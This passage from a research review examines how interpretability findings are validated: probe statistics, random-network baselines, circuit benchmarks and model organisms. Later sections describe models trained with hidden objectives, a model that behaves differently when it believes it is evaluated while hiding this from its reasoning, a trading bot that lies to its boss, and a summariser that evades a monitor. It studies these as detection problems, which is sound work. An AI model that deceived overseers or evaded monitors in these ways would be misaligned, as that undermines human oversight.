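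von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tried to separate falsehood from a cue of this kind. They collected 8,916 answers from language models that were playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and tested eight existing lie probes on them. Many failed, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. With a different character for each kind of answer, a probe could do well by recognising the character.

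### What would show that a criterion transfers

To show that a criterion transfers, researchers would need an outcome that isn't part of the criterion, such as accuracy after a cue reverses. They would choose a threshold using one group of concepts, datasets, prompts and networks, then apply the same threshold to others, changing one of these at a time. The criterion transfers if probes above the threshold still succeed about as often as before, and more often than those below it.

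Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' results allow a small test of this kind, with accuracy as the criterion and hard accuracy as the outcome. Eight of their ten kinds of probe learned at least partly from labels for whole images. The rank correlation between accuracy and hard accuracy is about 0.9 among those eight, but about zero when the two kinds trained only on outlines are included. Accuracy was therefore a good guide to which of the eight similar kinds would cope best with new backgrounds, but it didn't help in comparing them with the other two.

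A convincing test would need many examples of everything it varies. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would take about nine pairs of framings if the models differ as much as published scores suggest, and more if they differ less. The test should also include changes that researchers didn't plan for when they built the probes, like the long prompts on which some of Google's monitors failed. If the threshold has to change for every new problem, an investigator can still use the criterion to choose between probes for a single concept, but not to judge whether the network represents one concept better than another.

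## Whether a score could come from chance or selection

Some researchers think interpretability can use the existing standards of statistics and doesn't need its own. They would treat a probe's score as an estimate with a margin of error and ask whether a stated alternative, such as guessing or an untrained network, could have produced it. Others answer that a result can pass such a test and still reveal nothing about what the studied network does.

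### The best of forty layers

Bau Lab recommends training a probe at every layer and plotting the accuracies to see where the information appears. Investigators then naturally report the highest accuracy, which is a form of selection.

Suppose that a network has 40 layers, that none of them holds the concept, and that she tests each layer's probe on 100 balanced cases. Every probe is guessing, so it gets 50 cases right on average, with a standard deviation of 5. If the layers were independent, the best of the 40 would on average lie 2.16 standard deviations above the mean:

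$$50\% + 2.16 \times 5\% \approx 61\%.$$

A single guessing probe gets 61 or more cases right only 1.8% of the time, so the result looks significant. But the chance that at least one of 40 guessing probes does so is $1 - 0.982^{40}$, or about 51%. If she also tries ten token positions per layer, she has 400 probes, and the expected best score rises to about 65%. The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 40 layers and an overall threshold of 5%, a layer would need at least 66 correct answers.

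Real layers are not independent. Each one builds on the layer before, and all the probes face the same 100 cases, so they tend to be lucky together. If every pair of layers had the same correlation $\rho$, the expected best score would be roughly

$$50\% + 2.16 \times 5\% \times \sqrt{1-\rho},$$

which is 58% for a correlation of 0.5 and 53% for 0.9. Correlation therefore reduces the bias and makes the Bonferroni correction stricter than necessary. It also makes accidents look more convincing, because ten neighbouring layers at 59% may all reflect the same lucky draw.

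A permutation test takes the correlation into account. The investigator shuffles the labels, retrains all 40 probes, records the best accuracy and repeats this many times. She then compares the best accuracy she got with the real labels to the best accuracies from the shuffled runs.

She can also choose the layer using one set of cases and test it on another. Luck in the first set doesn't affect the score on the second, so the expected score in this example is 50%, regardless of the number of layers or their correlation. The margin of error is still about 10 points either way for 100 cases. If she dislikes the result and goes back to choose another layer, she reintroduces selection bias.

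Cross-validation, which trains on part of the data and tests on the rest in rotation, can make chance scores vary more than the standard formula predicts. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) found this for AUC by running its whole procedure on pure noise, so it used a standard deviation 1.4 times as large. For 50 positive and 50 negative cases, the same adjustment would raise the AUC needed for significance from about 0.60 to 0.63.

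### Testing with concept activation vectors

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) describe testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), their method for measuring whether a concept such as stripes influences a classification such as "zebra". The method includes a significance test.

The researcher first finds the concept vector $v$, with length 1, that separates pictures of stripes from random pictures at some layer. She then computes how the network's raw score for "zebra", $h_k$, responds when the activation of a zebra picture $x$ moves slightly along $v$:

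$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(f_l(x)\big) \cdot v .$$

If the gradient is $(0.3, -0.1)$ and $v$ is $(0.8, 0.6)$, the sensitivity $S(x)$ is 0.18, so moving the activation slightly in the "stripes" direction raises the score for "zebra". The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which $S(x)$ is positive.

Any two sets of pictures yield a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore keep the stripe pictures, draw new random pictures and train the vector again, typically 500 times. They then use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version in which the researcher also trains vectors to separate one random set from another, and tests whether the concept's average score differs from the average score of these random vectors.

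These comparisons are needed because a meaningless vector can have an extreme score. If the rest of the network is linear, the gradient is the same for every picture, so nearly any vector scores exactly 0 or 1. In one layer of an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras until the test filtered it out. Kim and colleagues also trained networks on pictures with captions that were sometimes wrong, then tested them without captions to measure how much each network relied on the picture itself. The TCAV scores closely followed this measure.

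The researcher chooses the number of runs in this test, and with enough runs even a small difference becomes significant. Suppose the scores average 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Over 20 runs, this is consistent with chance ($t = 0.67$), but over 500 it is highly significant ($t = 3.4$). The test also uses the same concept pictures in every run, so it can't show whether different pictures would change the result. Ramaswamy and colleagues got nearly perpendicular vectors for the same concept from two image collections.

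*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) found that the variance of the vector $v$ falls roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for $N$ random examples. But *α-TCAV* (2026) points out that the TCAV score may not become more stable as well. In a linear network that ignores the concept, the true sensitivity is zero, so the remaining error in $v$ determines the sign of the measured sensitivity. The score therefore keeps switching between 0 and 1, however small that error becomes.

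### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis found places in its brain that predicted the emotional content of the photographs. The researchers had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has similar problems. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a BERT model with random weights and correlated sentiment with the main directions of variation at each layer. Several correlations had p-values below 0.05. They deliberately didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and they don't expect these correlations to survive such a correction. They consider it harder to deal with scores that are far above chance but no higher than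 a random network would give.

Their remedy is to run the same analysis on $B$ randomised copies of the network. If $T_{\text{obs}}$ is the trained network's score and $T_b$ the score of copy $b$, then

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

If none of 100 copies with random weights matches the trained network's score, the p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. At a 5% threshold, a Bonferroni correction for 40 layers requires a p-value of at most 0.00125, which takes at least 799 copies. Comparing only the best layer of each network would avoid the need for this correction. Up to one random network in 20 will still pass at a 5% threshold, so Méloux and colleagues go too far in writing that no "dead salmons" (spurious findings) can remain after a test against fully random weights.

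They tried the test on three concepts with 100 random networks each. For sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers differed significantly. The layers that didn't differ may still have learned something, because random layers preserve much of the information about individual words, and training can remove some of it, as Zhang and Bowman found.

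The third concept was the location of places, tested in the small language model Pythia-160M. The random copies kept the trained word embeddings, and a probe on those embeddings reached an R-squared of about 0.45. After the embeddings passed through random layers, the score fell to about 0.38. The trained network's final layers scored significantly higher than 0.38, and Méloux and colleagues conclude that the network learns to encode space beyond what the embeddings contain. But a layer could beat 0.38 just by preserving the embeddings' information, so testing their conclusion requires comparing the final layers' score with 0.45.

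More broadly, they propose treating every explanation as a simplified model of the network, estimated from limited data. Researchers would state which questions the explanation has to answer, what form it may take and how they measure its errors. They would then report the remaining error, the uncertainty and the result of a test against a suitable alternative. For instance, randomising one block of layers tests whether that block matters. The proposal does not apply to exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses.

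### How many examples a comparison needs

Chance also affects comparisons between two probes. McNemar's test uses only the cases on which they disagree. If the first probe alone is right on $b$ cases and the second alone on $c$, the statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c},$$

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose one probe is right on 900 of 1,000 cases and the other on 880. If they disagree on 40 cases, split 30 to 10, the statistic is 10. If they disagree on 200, split 110 to 90, it is only 2.

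The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real difference, and researchers usually aim for 0.8. By a standard approximation, this takes $7.85\,d/g^2$ test cases, where $d$ is the share of cases on which the probes disagree and $g$ is the difference in their accuracy. The two examples would need about 800 and 3,900 cases.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, proposed a method for planning the size of the training set. The researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the gap $g$ between two probes. She then asks how many examples would guarantee that each probe's accuracy is within $g/2$ of the best its type can achieve. Their formula comes from learning theory:

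$$n = \frac{8}{g^2}\,\ln\frac{2|\mathcal F|}{\delta}.$$

Here $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of possible probes and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The formula squares the gap, so chance error in a pilot's estimate of the gap can greatly change the recommended number of training examples. For a comparison of BERT with simple word vectors on verb tense, the recommendations based on pilots of different sizes ranged from 158,000 to 4.6 million examples. In the experiments, about 16,000 were enough.

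The calculation also miscounts the possible probes. A linear probe on 768 numbers has 769 weights, each with $2^{32}$ possible values, so there are $(2^{32})^{769}$ possible probes, but Zhu and colleagues use $2^{32} \times 769$. In another of their comparisons, the correct count would raise the recommendation from 22,000 examples to about 8 million. Their recommendations were large enough in the experiments they ran, but the theory doesn't guarantee this. It seems better to estimate the power directly, by resampling the pilot cases and counting how often McNemar's test detects the difference. Zhu and colleagues checked their recommendations this way.

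A tiny gap between two probes in the pilot may mean that there is no real difference, which would make the recommended sample size meaningless. A linear probe and a small neural probe for detecting swapped words were still indistinguishable on 16,384 test cases.

### A protocol in five parts

Barez and colleagues propose a broader evaluation, of which statistical uncertainty is only one element. They think that a strong method should do well on all five parts:

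| Part | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the method's importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the two across inputs |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts of the network explain? | Share of inputs on which intervening on them has a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive new random seeds, settings and wordings? | Overlap between the features found with different seeds |
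| Causal validity | Are the identified parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | Share of performance lost without them |
| Human interpretability | Does the explanation help people? | Improvement in how well people predict the network's behaviour |

Researchers would define the behaviour and success criteria, choose baselines such as random directions, and apply the method with different seeds and settings. They would then measure all five parts and report failures as well as successes. For a probe, the survey stresses using new samples of training data, intervening on the probe's direction and looking for confounding factors.

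Barez and colleagues admit that other measures could be equally valid, that the thresholds lack a firm basis, and that the full evaluation may be too expensive for large studies. Tests with people are slow and subjective, and a method that does well on one task may do badly on another.

Some of the measures also depend on how many settings or controls the researcher uses. One measure of stability is the difference between the best and worst results across settings, divided by the average. For probes that guess on 100 cases, it would average about 0.11 with two independent settings and 0.43 with 40. The measure of specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the summed effects on the target and a list of control behaviours. If an intervention lowers the score on the target by 30 points and on each of two controls by 10, its specificity is 0.6. With two more controls like these,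 it would be 0.43. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same settings and controls.

### What statistics can and cannot settle

A test against guessing can rule out luck, but with enough data nearly any probe will pass it. On 10,000 balanced cases, an accuracy of 51% is statistically significant. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that a language model's activations almost always determine the prompt, so we know before testing that they contain information about any concept the prompt determines. A significant result then mostly shows that the investigator had enough cases and a suitable probe.

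A direction's score can be statistically significant without any sign that the model uses the direction. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looked for a direction that tracks whether a language model gives in. In one model, the direction scored 0.632, clearly better than with shuffled labels, but removing it did not change the model's behaviour. Removing a direction that scored 0.710 in another model also had no effect. Only removing the direction with the highest score changed behaviour. The paper suggests that a useful threshold lies above the level needed for significance, but does not give a number because it has results from only three models.

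Collecting more data doesn't remove a confound. If the horses in a dataset stand on grass, more pictures of the same kind only give a more precise estimate of how well a grass detector does. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, recommends methods for multiple testing when researchers screen thousands of neurons. It also notes that researchers have no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise.

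Sometimes several explanations fit the data equally well. Méloux and colleagues illustrate this with a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, into two places, $A$ and $B$, and outputs 1 if either copy is 1. One researcher sets $B$ to 0, sees that the output is still always right and concludes that the network uses only $A$. Another sets $A$ to 0 and concludes that it uses only $B$. Repeating either experiment would not reveal the mistake. But when the input is 0, setting either copy to 1 changes the output to 1, which shows that the network uses both. In a large network, researchers don't know in advance which interventions would distinguish between the explanations.

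## Whether the standards can be tested where the truth is known

In most experiments so far, nobody knew whether the network represented the concept, so nobody could check whether a high score had led to the right conclusion. The exceptions were small and artificial, such as Garg's simulated meta-analyses, the random networks of Kutluozen and colleagues, and the activations that Korznikov and colleagues built from a list of known directions. Other researchers apply the same idea to full language models by training a known property into them. Researchers disagree about whether a method that finds a planted property would also find one that arose in ordinary training.

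### Explanations made worse on purpose

Researchers can test a measure by applying it to explanations they already know how to rank by quality. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) tests measures of faithfulness this way, for methods that explain image classifiers without labelled concepts. Such a method finds concept vectors for each class and gives each vector an importance. The explanation is faithful if someone could work out the classifier's output from it, so every measure of faithfulness needs a rule that turns concept scores into class scores.

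At a classifier's last layer, a perfect explanation exists. Apart from a constant, the raw score for class $i$ is

$$y_i = w_i \cdot h = \lVert w_i \rVert \left(\frac{w_i}{\lVert w_i \rVert} \cdot h\right),$$

so the direction of $w_i$ can serve as the concept and its length as the importance. Kumar and Ahuja first scored this explanation, then replaced the importances with random numbers, and finally replaced the concepts too. A sound measure should give the first version a perfect score and the other two progressively worse ones.

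They compared three measures on a ResNet-50 that classifies photographs of objects. C-SHAP-Eval trains a small network, with about a million weights, to rebuild the activation from the concept scores, then runs the classifier's last layer on the result. ICE-Eval rebuilds the activation with a fixed formula. SURF, their own proposal, multiplies each concept score by its importance and adds up the products. The errors below are half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted class probabilities, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

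| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Random importances and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SHAP-Eval | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| ICE-Eval | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

C-SHAP-Eval rated random concepts far above the perfect explanation. Its rule picked the classifier's top class 97.6% of the time with random concepts and 9% of the time with the perfect explanation. But the average error in the raw class scores rose from about 2 to 168, so a researcher who checked them would have noticed the problem. The reversal also disappeared when Kumar and Ahuja trained the small network with a different loss, although C-SHAP-Eval then gave everything poor scores. ICE-Eval did give random concepts lower scores, but it failed to detect random importances because its rule never uses importances.

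Only SURF passed the whole check, but its rule has the same form as the layer it describes, which guarantees a perfect score. The check shows that SURF detects severe damage, but doesn't show whether it ranks realistic explanations correctly. SURF also works only at the last layer, and researchers usually want to interpret earlier ones.

On the same classifier, SURF gave seven existing methods errors ranging from 0.195, for a sparse autoencoder, to 0.932. Three did about as badly as the fully random explanation, or worse. One of them, CRAFT, still picked the classifier's top class 90.6% of the time, so it would have looked good if only the top class had been checked.

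### A circuit built to order

A known answer can also test the methods that locate mechanisms. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, built a benchmark for this purpose. Part of it concerns circuits, which are the components and connections that carry out a task. For most networks nobody knows the true circuit, so Mueller and colleagues measure how well a proposed circuit $C$ reproduces the behaviour of the whole network $N$. They replace all activations outside the circuit with activations from a different input and compute

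$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is the difference in raw score between two candidate answers and $\varnothing$ is the network with everything replaced. They do this for circuits that keep between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and report the average distance of $f$ from 1. The best possible distance is 0.

For one network they do know the circuit, because they trained the network to complete sentences with the right name by means of a circuit chosen in advance. There they report the AUC with which a method's importance scores separate the connections inside the circuit from the rest. These are some of the results on the name task:

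| Method | AUC on the known circuit (higher is better) | Distance on GPT-2 Small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching, one connection at a time | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient estimate of patching, in several steps | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Gradient estimate, replacing activations with their average | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Similarity between connected components, no intervention | 0.71 | 0.42 |

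Exact patching was the best of ten methods on GPT-2 and the worst on the known circuit, where it usually ranked true connections below false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest it may do badly because it is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because the effects of changing single connections may not predict the effect of changing many at once.

The reversal is part of a wider mismatch between the two columns. Their rank correlation across the ten methods is about zero, and it rises only to about 0.35 when exact patching is excluded. This could be because circuits deliberately trained into a network differ from those that arise in ordinary training, or because a circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour without being the one the network uses. The benchmark can't separate these explanations because the columns differ in both the network and the measure.

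The other part of the benchmark uses interchange interventions to look for the variables of a hypothesised algorithm. In one task the network adds two-digit numbers, and the hypothesis is that it carries the one as people do. The carry is 1 for 17 + 25 and 0 for 30 + 47, so copying the carry from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 42 to 32. Distributed alignment search produced this kind of change in 54% of cases on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over layers, and in 31% on Gemma 2 2B, which is no better than chance.

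These low scores are hard to interpret because the benchmark's "known answer", that each network carries the one when it adds, is only a hypothesis here. Mueller and colleagues point out that the carry variable may be absent, or present in a form that the linear methods can't find.

The results are more useful for tasks on which some method succeeds. The hypothesis for multiple-choice questions is that the network first works out the position of the right answer and then looks up its letter. For the position, the search averaged 77% accuracy on Gemma, compared with 63% for picking out individual neurons with a learned mask, 51% for picking out sparse autoencoder features, and 44% for swapping the entire activation. The search had an advantage because it trains its directions on the same kind of swap used in the test. Neurons and autoencoder features were compared on equal terms, and the autoencoder's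 training brought no benefit.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition on the same benchmark, reports that non-linear methods substantially improved results in this part. This may mean networks store some variables non-linearly. But Sutter and colleagues showed that a flexible enough non-linear map can align a network with an algorithm the network doesn't carry out, so these gains need to be compared with results on random networks before they count as discoveries.

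### How the property got there

A model organism is a network deliberately trained to have a known property. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran a blind test in which teams of investigators found such a network's hidden objective using sparse autoencoders and other tools. Successes like this suggest that interpretability methods work well. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such successes depend on how researchers trained the property into the network.

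Researchers trained 61 small language models, with about a billion weights each, to have one of three harmless habits: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military contexts. Some models learned from example conversations, some from documents that mention the habit, and some from pairs of answers in which the preferred answer showed the habit. In half of these cases, the researchers mixed in unrelated data. In a more realistic version, they rewrote part of the preference data from the original training of the language model OLMo 2, so that the habit developed along with everything else the model learned at that stage.

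A stronger habit is easier to find, so Szablewski and colleagues adjusted the training until the networks within each family showed the habit about equally often. With a few exceptions, the rates were within six percentage points of the rate for the more realistically trained network. They also dropped networks whose habit a language model could guess from ordinary outputs.

They then tried four techniques, none of which is a labelled probe. An activation oracle is a verbaliser that answers questions about activations. Steering takes the average difference between the trained network's activations and the original's, scales it up, and adds it to the activations to try to make the network show its habit on unrelated prompts. The logit lens and the Jacobian lens translate activations into the words they make more likely. A language model that hasn't been told the habit reads the results from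 the oracles and from steering, then guesses the habit.

With all four techniques, results varied widely between networks that had the same habit to the same degree. The differences were especially large for distilled networks, which learned the habit from the outputs of another trained network. These are the average shares of correct guesses with activation oracles:

| Networks | Correct guesses |
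|---|---|
| All directly trained networks | 41.1% |
| Trained with rewritten preference data | 10.8% |
| Distilled from networks trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from networks trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from networks trained on preferences | 5.6% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that ordinary fine-tuning leaves traces of its unnatural data in a network, and that a distilled network doesn't inherit these traces. If so, some earlier successes came from detecting the traces as well as the habit.

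No simple rule predicted which networks would be hard for the oracles. An earlier study had found that mixing in unrelated data hid the habit, but here it made the oracles clearly less accurate in only two of eight comparisons. It made them clearly more accurate in two others and made little difference in the remaining four. Changing the base network sometimes changed which form of training was easiest to detect. The order of the training data mattered little, but the researchers tested this only for the cake facts, which were hard to find anyway.

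The evidence comes from very small models with trivial behaviors, and larger networks may differ. But it does show that success on one model organism is weak evidence of success on another, even when both have the same property.

### A label for each prompt

The habits in that experiment are fixed properties of a network, but evaluation awareness varies from prompt to prompt. Developers usually measure it by counting mentions of being tested in a network's written reasoning, but this count can be misleading. The UK AI Security Institute found spontaneous mentions in 2.3% of cases for Claude Opus 4.6, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5. When asked afterwards, however, Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of the evaluations, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5.

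A probe could detect that a network is aware of being evaluated even when the network doesn't mention it, but to test the probe, researchers must know which prompts the network recognised as evaluations. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, built a network that labels these prompts in its answers. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that put a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. They then trained the network not to discuss evaluation in its reasoning.

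How often the sign appears depends on what the prompt says about evaluation. On a set of harmful requests, the sign appeared in 5.0% of answers when the prompt didn't mention evaluation, in 94.3% when the prompt said that this was an evaluation, and in none when the prompt said that it was not.

Donnelly and colleagues then set up ten linear probes, 22 ways of reading the Jacobian lens and 18 ways of questioning an activation oracle, all without using the sign. They tested how well each predicted the sign from activations recorded before it appeared. The table gives the AUC for activations recorded just before the network starts reasoning. WildChat contains real conversations with users, BBH contains reasoning problems, and the other two sets contain prompts with cues that suggest an evaluation.

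| Test prompts | Best linear probe | Another linear probe, TH-16 | Best lens reading | Best oracle question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH | 0.850 | 0.931 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 | 0.516 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 | 0.717 | 0.632 |

These modest medians are still too favourable, because Donnelly and colleagues picked the best version of each method after seeing the results. Including BBH inflates them further. Its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUC of 0.973. Without BBH, the medians of the three best versions fall to 0.527, 0.657 and 0.562.

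The oracle is a copy of the original network with a small trained add-on. As a control, Donnelly and colleagues put the same 18 questions to the copy with the add-on switched off. The best question for that version gave a median of 0.580, not far below the trained oracle's 0.632.

TH-16 was useless as a probe on WildChat, but adding its direction to the activations raised the share of answers with the sign from 14.8% to 37.5%, and subtracting it lowered the share to 0.9%. A direction can therefore control a behaviour without predicting when it will occur, so intervention and prediction tests can give conflicting results even when researchers have a label for every prompt.

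The label is itself an imperfect measure of awareness. The sign tended to appear on prompts that the original network had described as test questions (a rank correlation of 0.42), but not on prompts whose intent had made it suspicious (−0.09). On two sets of agent tasks, the sign appeared in at most 6.3% of answers even when the prompt stated that this was an evaluation. The network presumably understood the statement but did not apply its rule. A probe that correctly detected awareness in those cases would get a lower score. The experiment therefore shows that none of these methods reliably predicts the sign, but it is weaker evidence that none detects awareness.

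### Labels for deception

Deception is a harder case because researchers disagree about which examples count as deception. Work on detectors usually concerns strategic deception, in which a system tries to make someone believe something false in order to achieve a goal. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) tested a detector on scenarios including one in which a language model plays a trading bot. The model receives an inside tip, can trade on it in violation of company policy, and then has to tell its boss whether it had inside information. If the model traded on the tip and denies having had inside information, the researchers can label the answer deceptive.

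In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) doubt that this label is reliable, because the prompt effectively instructs the model to play a character. An actor who says false things on stage isn't trying to deceive the audience. A similar test casts the model as an agent who guards secret documents and has to hide a security breach from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied as if writing fiction, describing its own rigid posture and steady voice between lines of dialogue. When the researchers asked it what job the author of such prompts probably had, it often named AI safety research.

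Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and label an honest claim as a lie. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, another company's model. A researcher might label its later claim to be Qwen as a lie, but it was very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. When given less plausible roles, by contrast, it nearly always identified itself as Gemini once told to stop playing. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt may have changed what the model believed, in which case the claim was honest.

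A third difficulty is that deceptive behaviour need not involve a plan. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Neither has to think about what anyone believes, but a poker player who bluffs does. A language model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. So even with model organisms, where researchers know what they trained the network to do, they don't know whether it learned a reflex or a strategy.

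Wrong labels can make the worse of two detectors look better. Suppose 30% of the examples labelled deceptive are actually role play, and a perfect detector of deceptive intent gives those the same low score as the honest examples. It ranks a "deceptive" example above an honest one 70% of the time and ties them the other 30%, so its AUC is $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. A cruder detector that flags any false statement, even in fiction, gets an AUC of 1.

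One of several workarounds that Smith and colleagues consider is to take labels from the model's written reasoning, where an explicit intention to deceive is usually clear. But every positive example then contains words about deception, so a detector that only recognises such words will pass. The method also mislabels deception as honesty when the model doesn't write it down.

Another approach is to detect statements that the model itself believes to be false. This still requires establishing what the model believes, but not what it intends. It would also miss deception that uses only true statements. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, a model learned to summarise loan applications so that a second model would favour certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model described applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically,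 which may not have required any false statements.

Smith and colleagues suggest testing whether the behaviour depends on what the other party believes. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably following a habit. With a language model, researchers can change the prompt so that the listener already knows the truth, then check whether the model still makes the false statement. Each scenario takes careful work. The evidence from Smith and colleagues comes mainly from small studies of Google's models, which is enough to cast doubt on the labels in popular tests but not to show that good labels are impossible.

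### Whether verbalisers report on the network

A probe outputs a number, whereas a verbaliser outputs free text, which can include information already stored in its weights. Some verbalisers need no extra training. Patchscopes, for example, copies one token's activation into a prompt such as "What is the name of the city?", usually in a second copy of the studied network, which then continues the text. Others, including LatentQA and activation oracles, need extra training.

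In a common test, the studied network reads a text that mentions a country, for example the United States, and the verbaliser has to name its currency. The answer counts as correct if the right word appears anywhere in the first 20 tokens. Patchscopes has more chances to score by luck, because it inserts the activation at each layer in turn and counts as correct if any of the resulting answers is right. If each of 32 layers independently had a 1% chance of a lucky answer, the score would be about 28%.

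*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) compares verbalisers with a baseline that works like Garg's floor. The baseline gives the same kind of language model the original text and the question, without any activation. On six kinds of fact, the baseline averaged 0.64 with Llama 3.1 8B, the same as a verbaliser trained with LatentQA, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the baseline beat both verbalisers. A high score on this test is therefore no evidence that a verbaliser reports anything beyond the text.

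They also showed how a verbaliser could succeed without using knowledge stored in the studied network. They trained a language model to reconstruct the input text from the activations of layer 15, then had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstruction. Its average was again 0.64. The verbaliser may likewise recover the text internally and answer from its own knowledge.

To separate the two sources of knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the studied network on biographies of fictional people. In the first version, each person's attributes fitted the stereotypes associated with the name, and the LatentQA verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time. When they shuffled the attributes between people, its accuracy fell to 3%. When they invented both the names and the attributes, its accuracy was 0% for every attribute, although the studied network had learned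 the facts.

The last result is weaker evidence against the verbaliser than it seems, because correct answers would have required invented words that it had never seen. Li and colleagues removed this problem in a further experiment by training the verbaliser itself on facts about invented people. They then used it on two networks, one that had learned such facts and one that hadn't. Averaged over six attributes, its accuracy was 0.24 on the network that had learned the facts and 0.27 on the other. Patchscopes averaged 0.35 and 0.37 respectively. If the answers came from the activations, accuracy should have been clearly higher on the first network. But a linear probe on that network averaged only 0.25, so its activations may not have contained much that any method could read.

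The model organisms of Szablewski and colleagues are a fairer test of verbalisers. The oracles received activations from prompts unrelated to the habit, so they could not infer it from the text or from general knowledge, and they almost never succeeded by accident. Their 41% accuracy on the directly trained networks is therefore good evidence that oracles can provide information about a network that its input doesn't contain. However, these oracles received the difference between the trained network's activations and the original network's. Szablewski and colleagues found that the techniques generally did worse without the original for comparison, and an investigator who suspects that a network has acquired a bad habit may not have a copy without it.

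### What would make such a test convincing

Researchers would first have to establish whether the network has the property without using the method they are testing, by changing the situation and watching how the network behaves. Donnelly and colleagues did this when they told their network whether it was being evaluated. For deception, researchers would change what the listener knows. They should leave out of the scoring any examples where the network doesn't respond as expected, because nobody knows the right label for them.

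Each network with the property also needs a control network that had the same kind of training but lacks the property. Otherwise a method can succeed just by detecting fine-tuning. Szablewski and colleagues partly controlled for this by checking how often a technique seemed to find one habit in networks trained to have another.

The number of networks matters more than the number of prompts. If a method finds the property in 6 of 10 networks, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 26% to 88%, however many prompts the researchers used on each network. If all ten networks come from one training recipe, the interval applies only to networks trained with that recipe. Before they see the labels, researchers should also choose which version of each method they will report.

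None of this shows that planted properties resemble natural ones. To test that, researchers need known truths that nobody planted. Li and colleagues propose studying a network whose training data extend to a later date than the verbaliser's, so that it has learned about events the verbaliser can't know. They also suggest collecting inputs to which two networks naturally give different answers, and checking whether a verbaliser built from one network changes its answer when it reads the other's activations. Researchers could then rank the same methods on planted and on natural properties. If the rankings agreed across many properties, model organisms would be a reasonable substitute where the truth is unknown. If they disagreed as much as the two columns of the circuit benchmark do, a good score on a model organism would be weak evidence about any other network.
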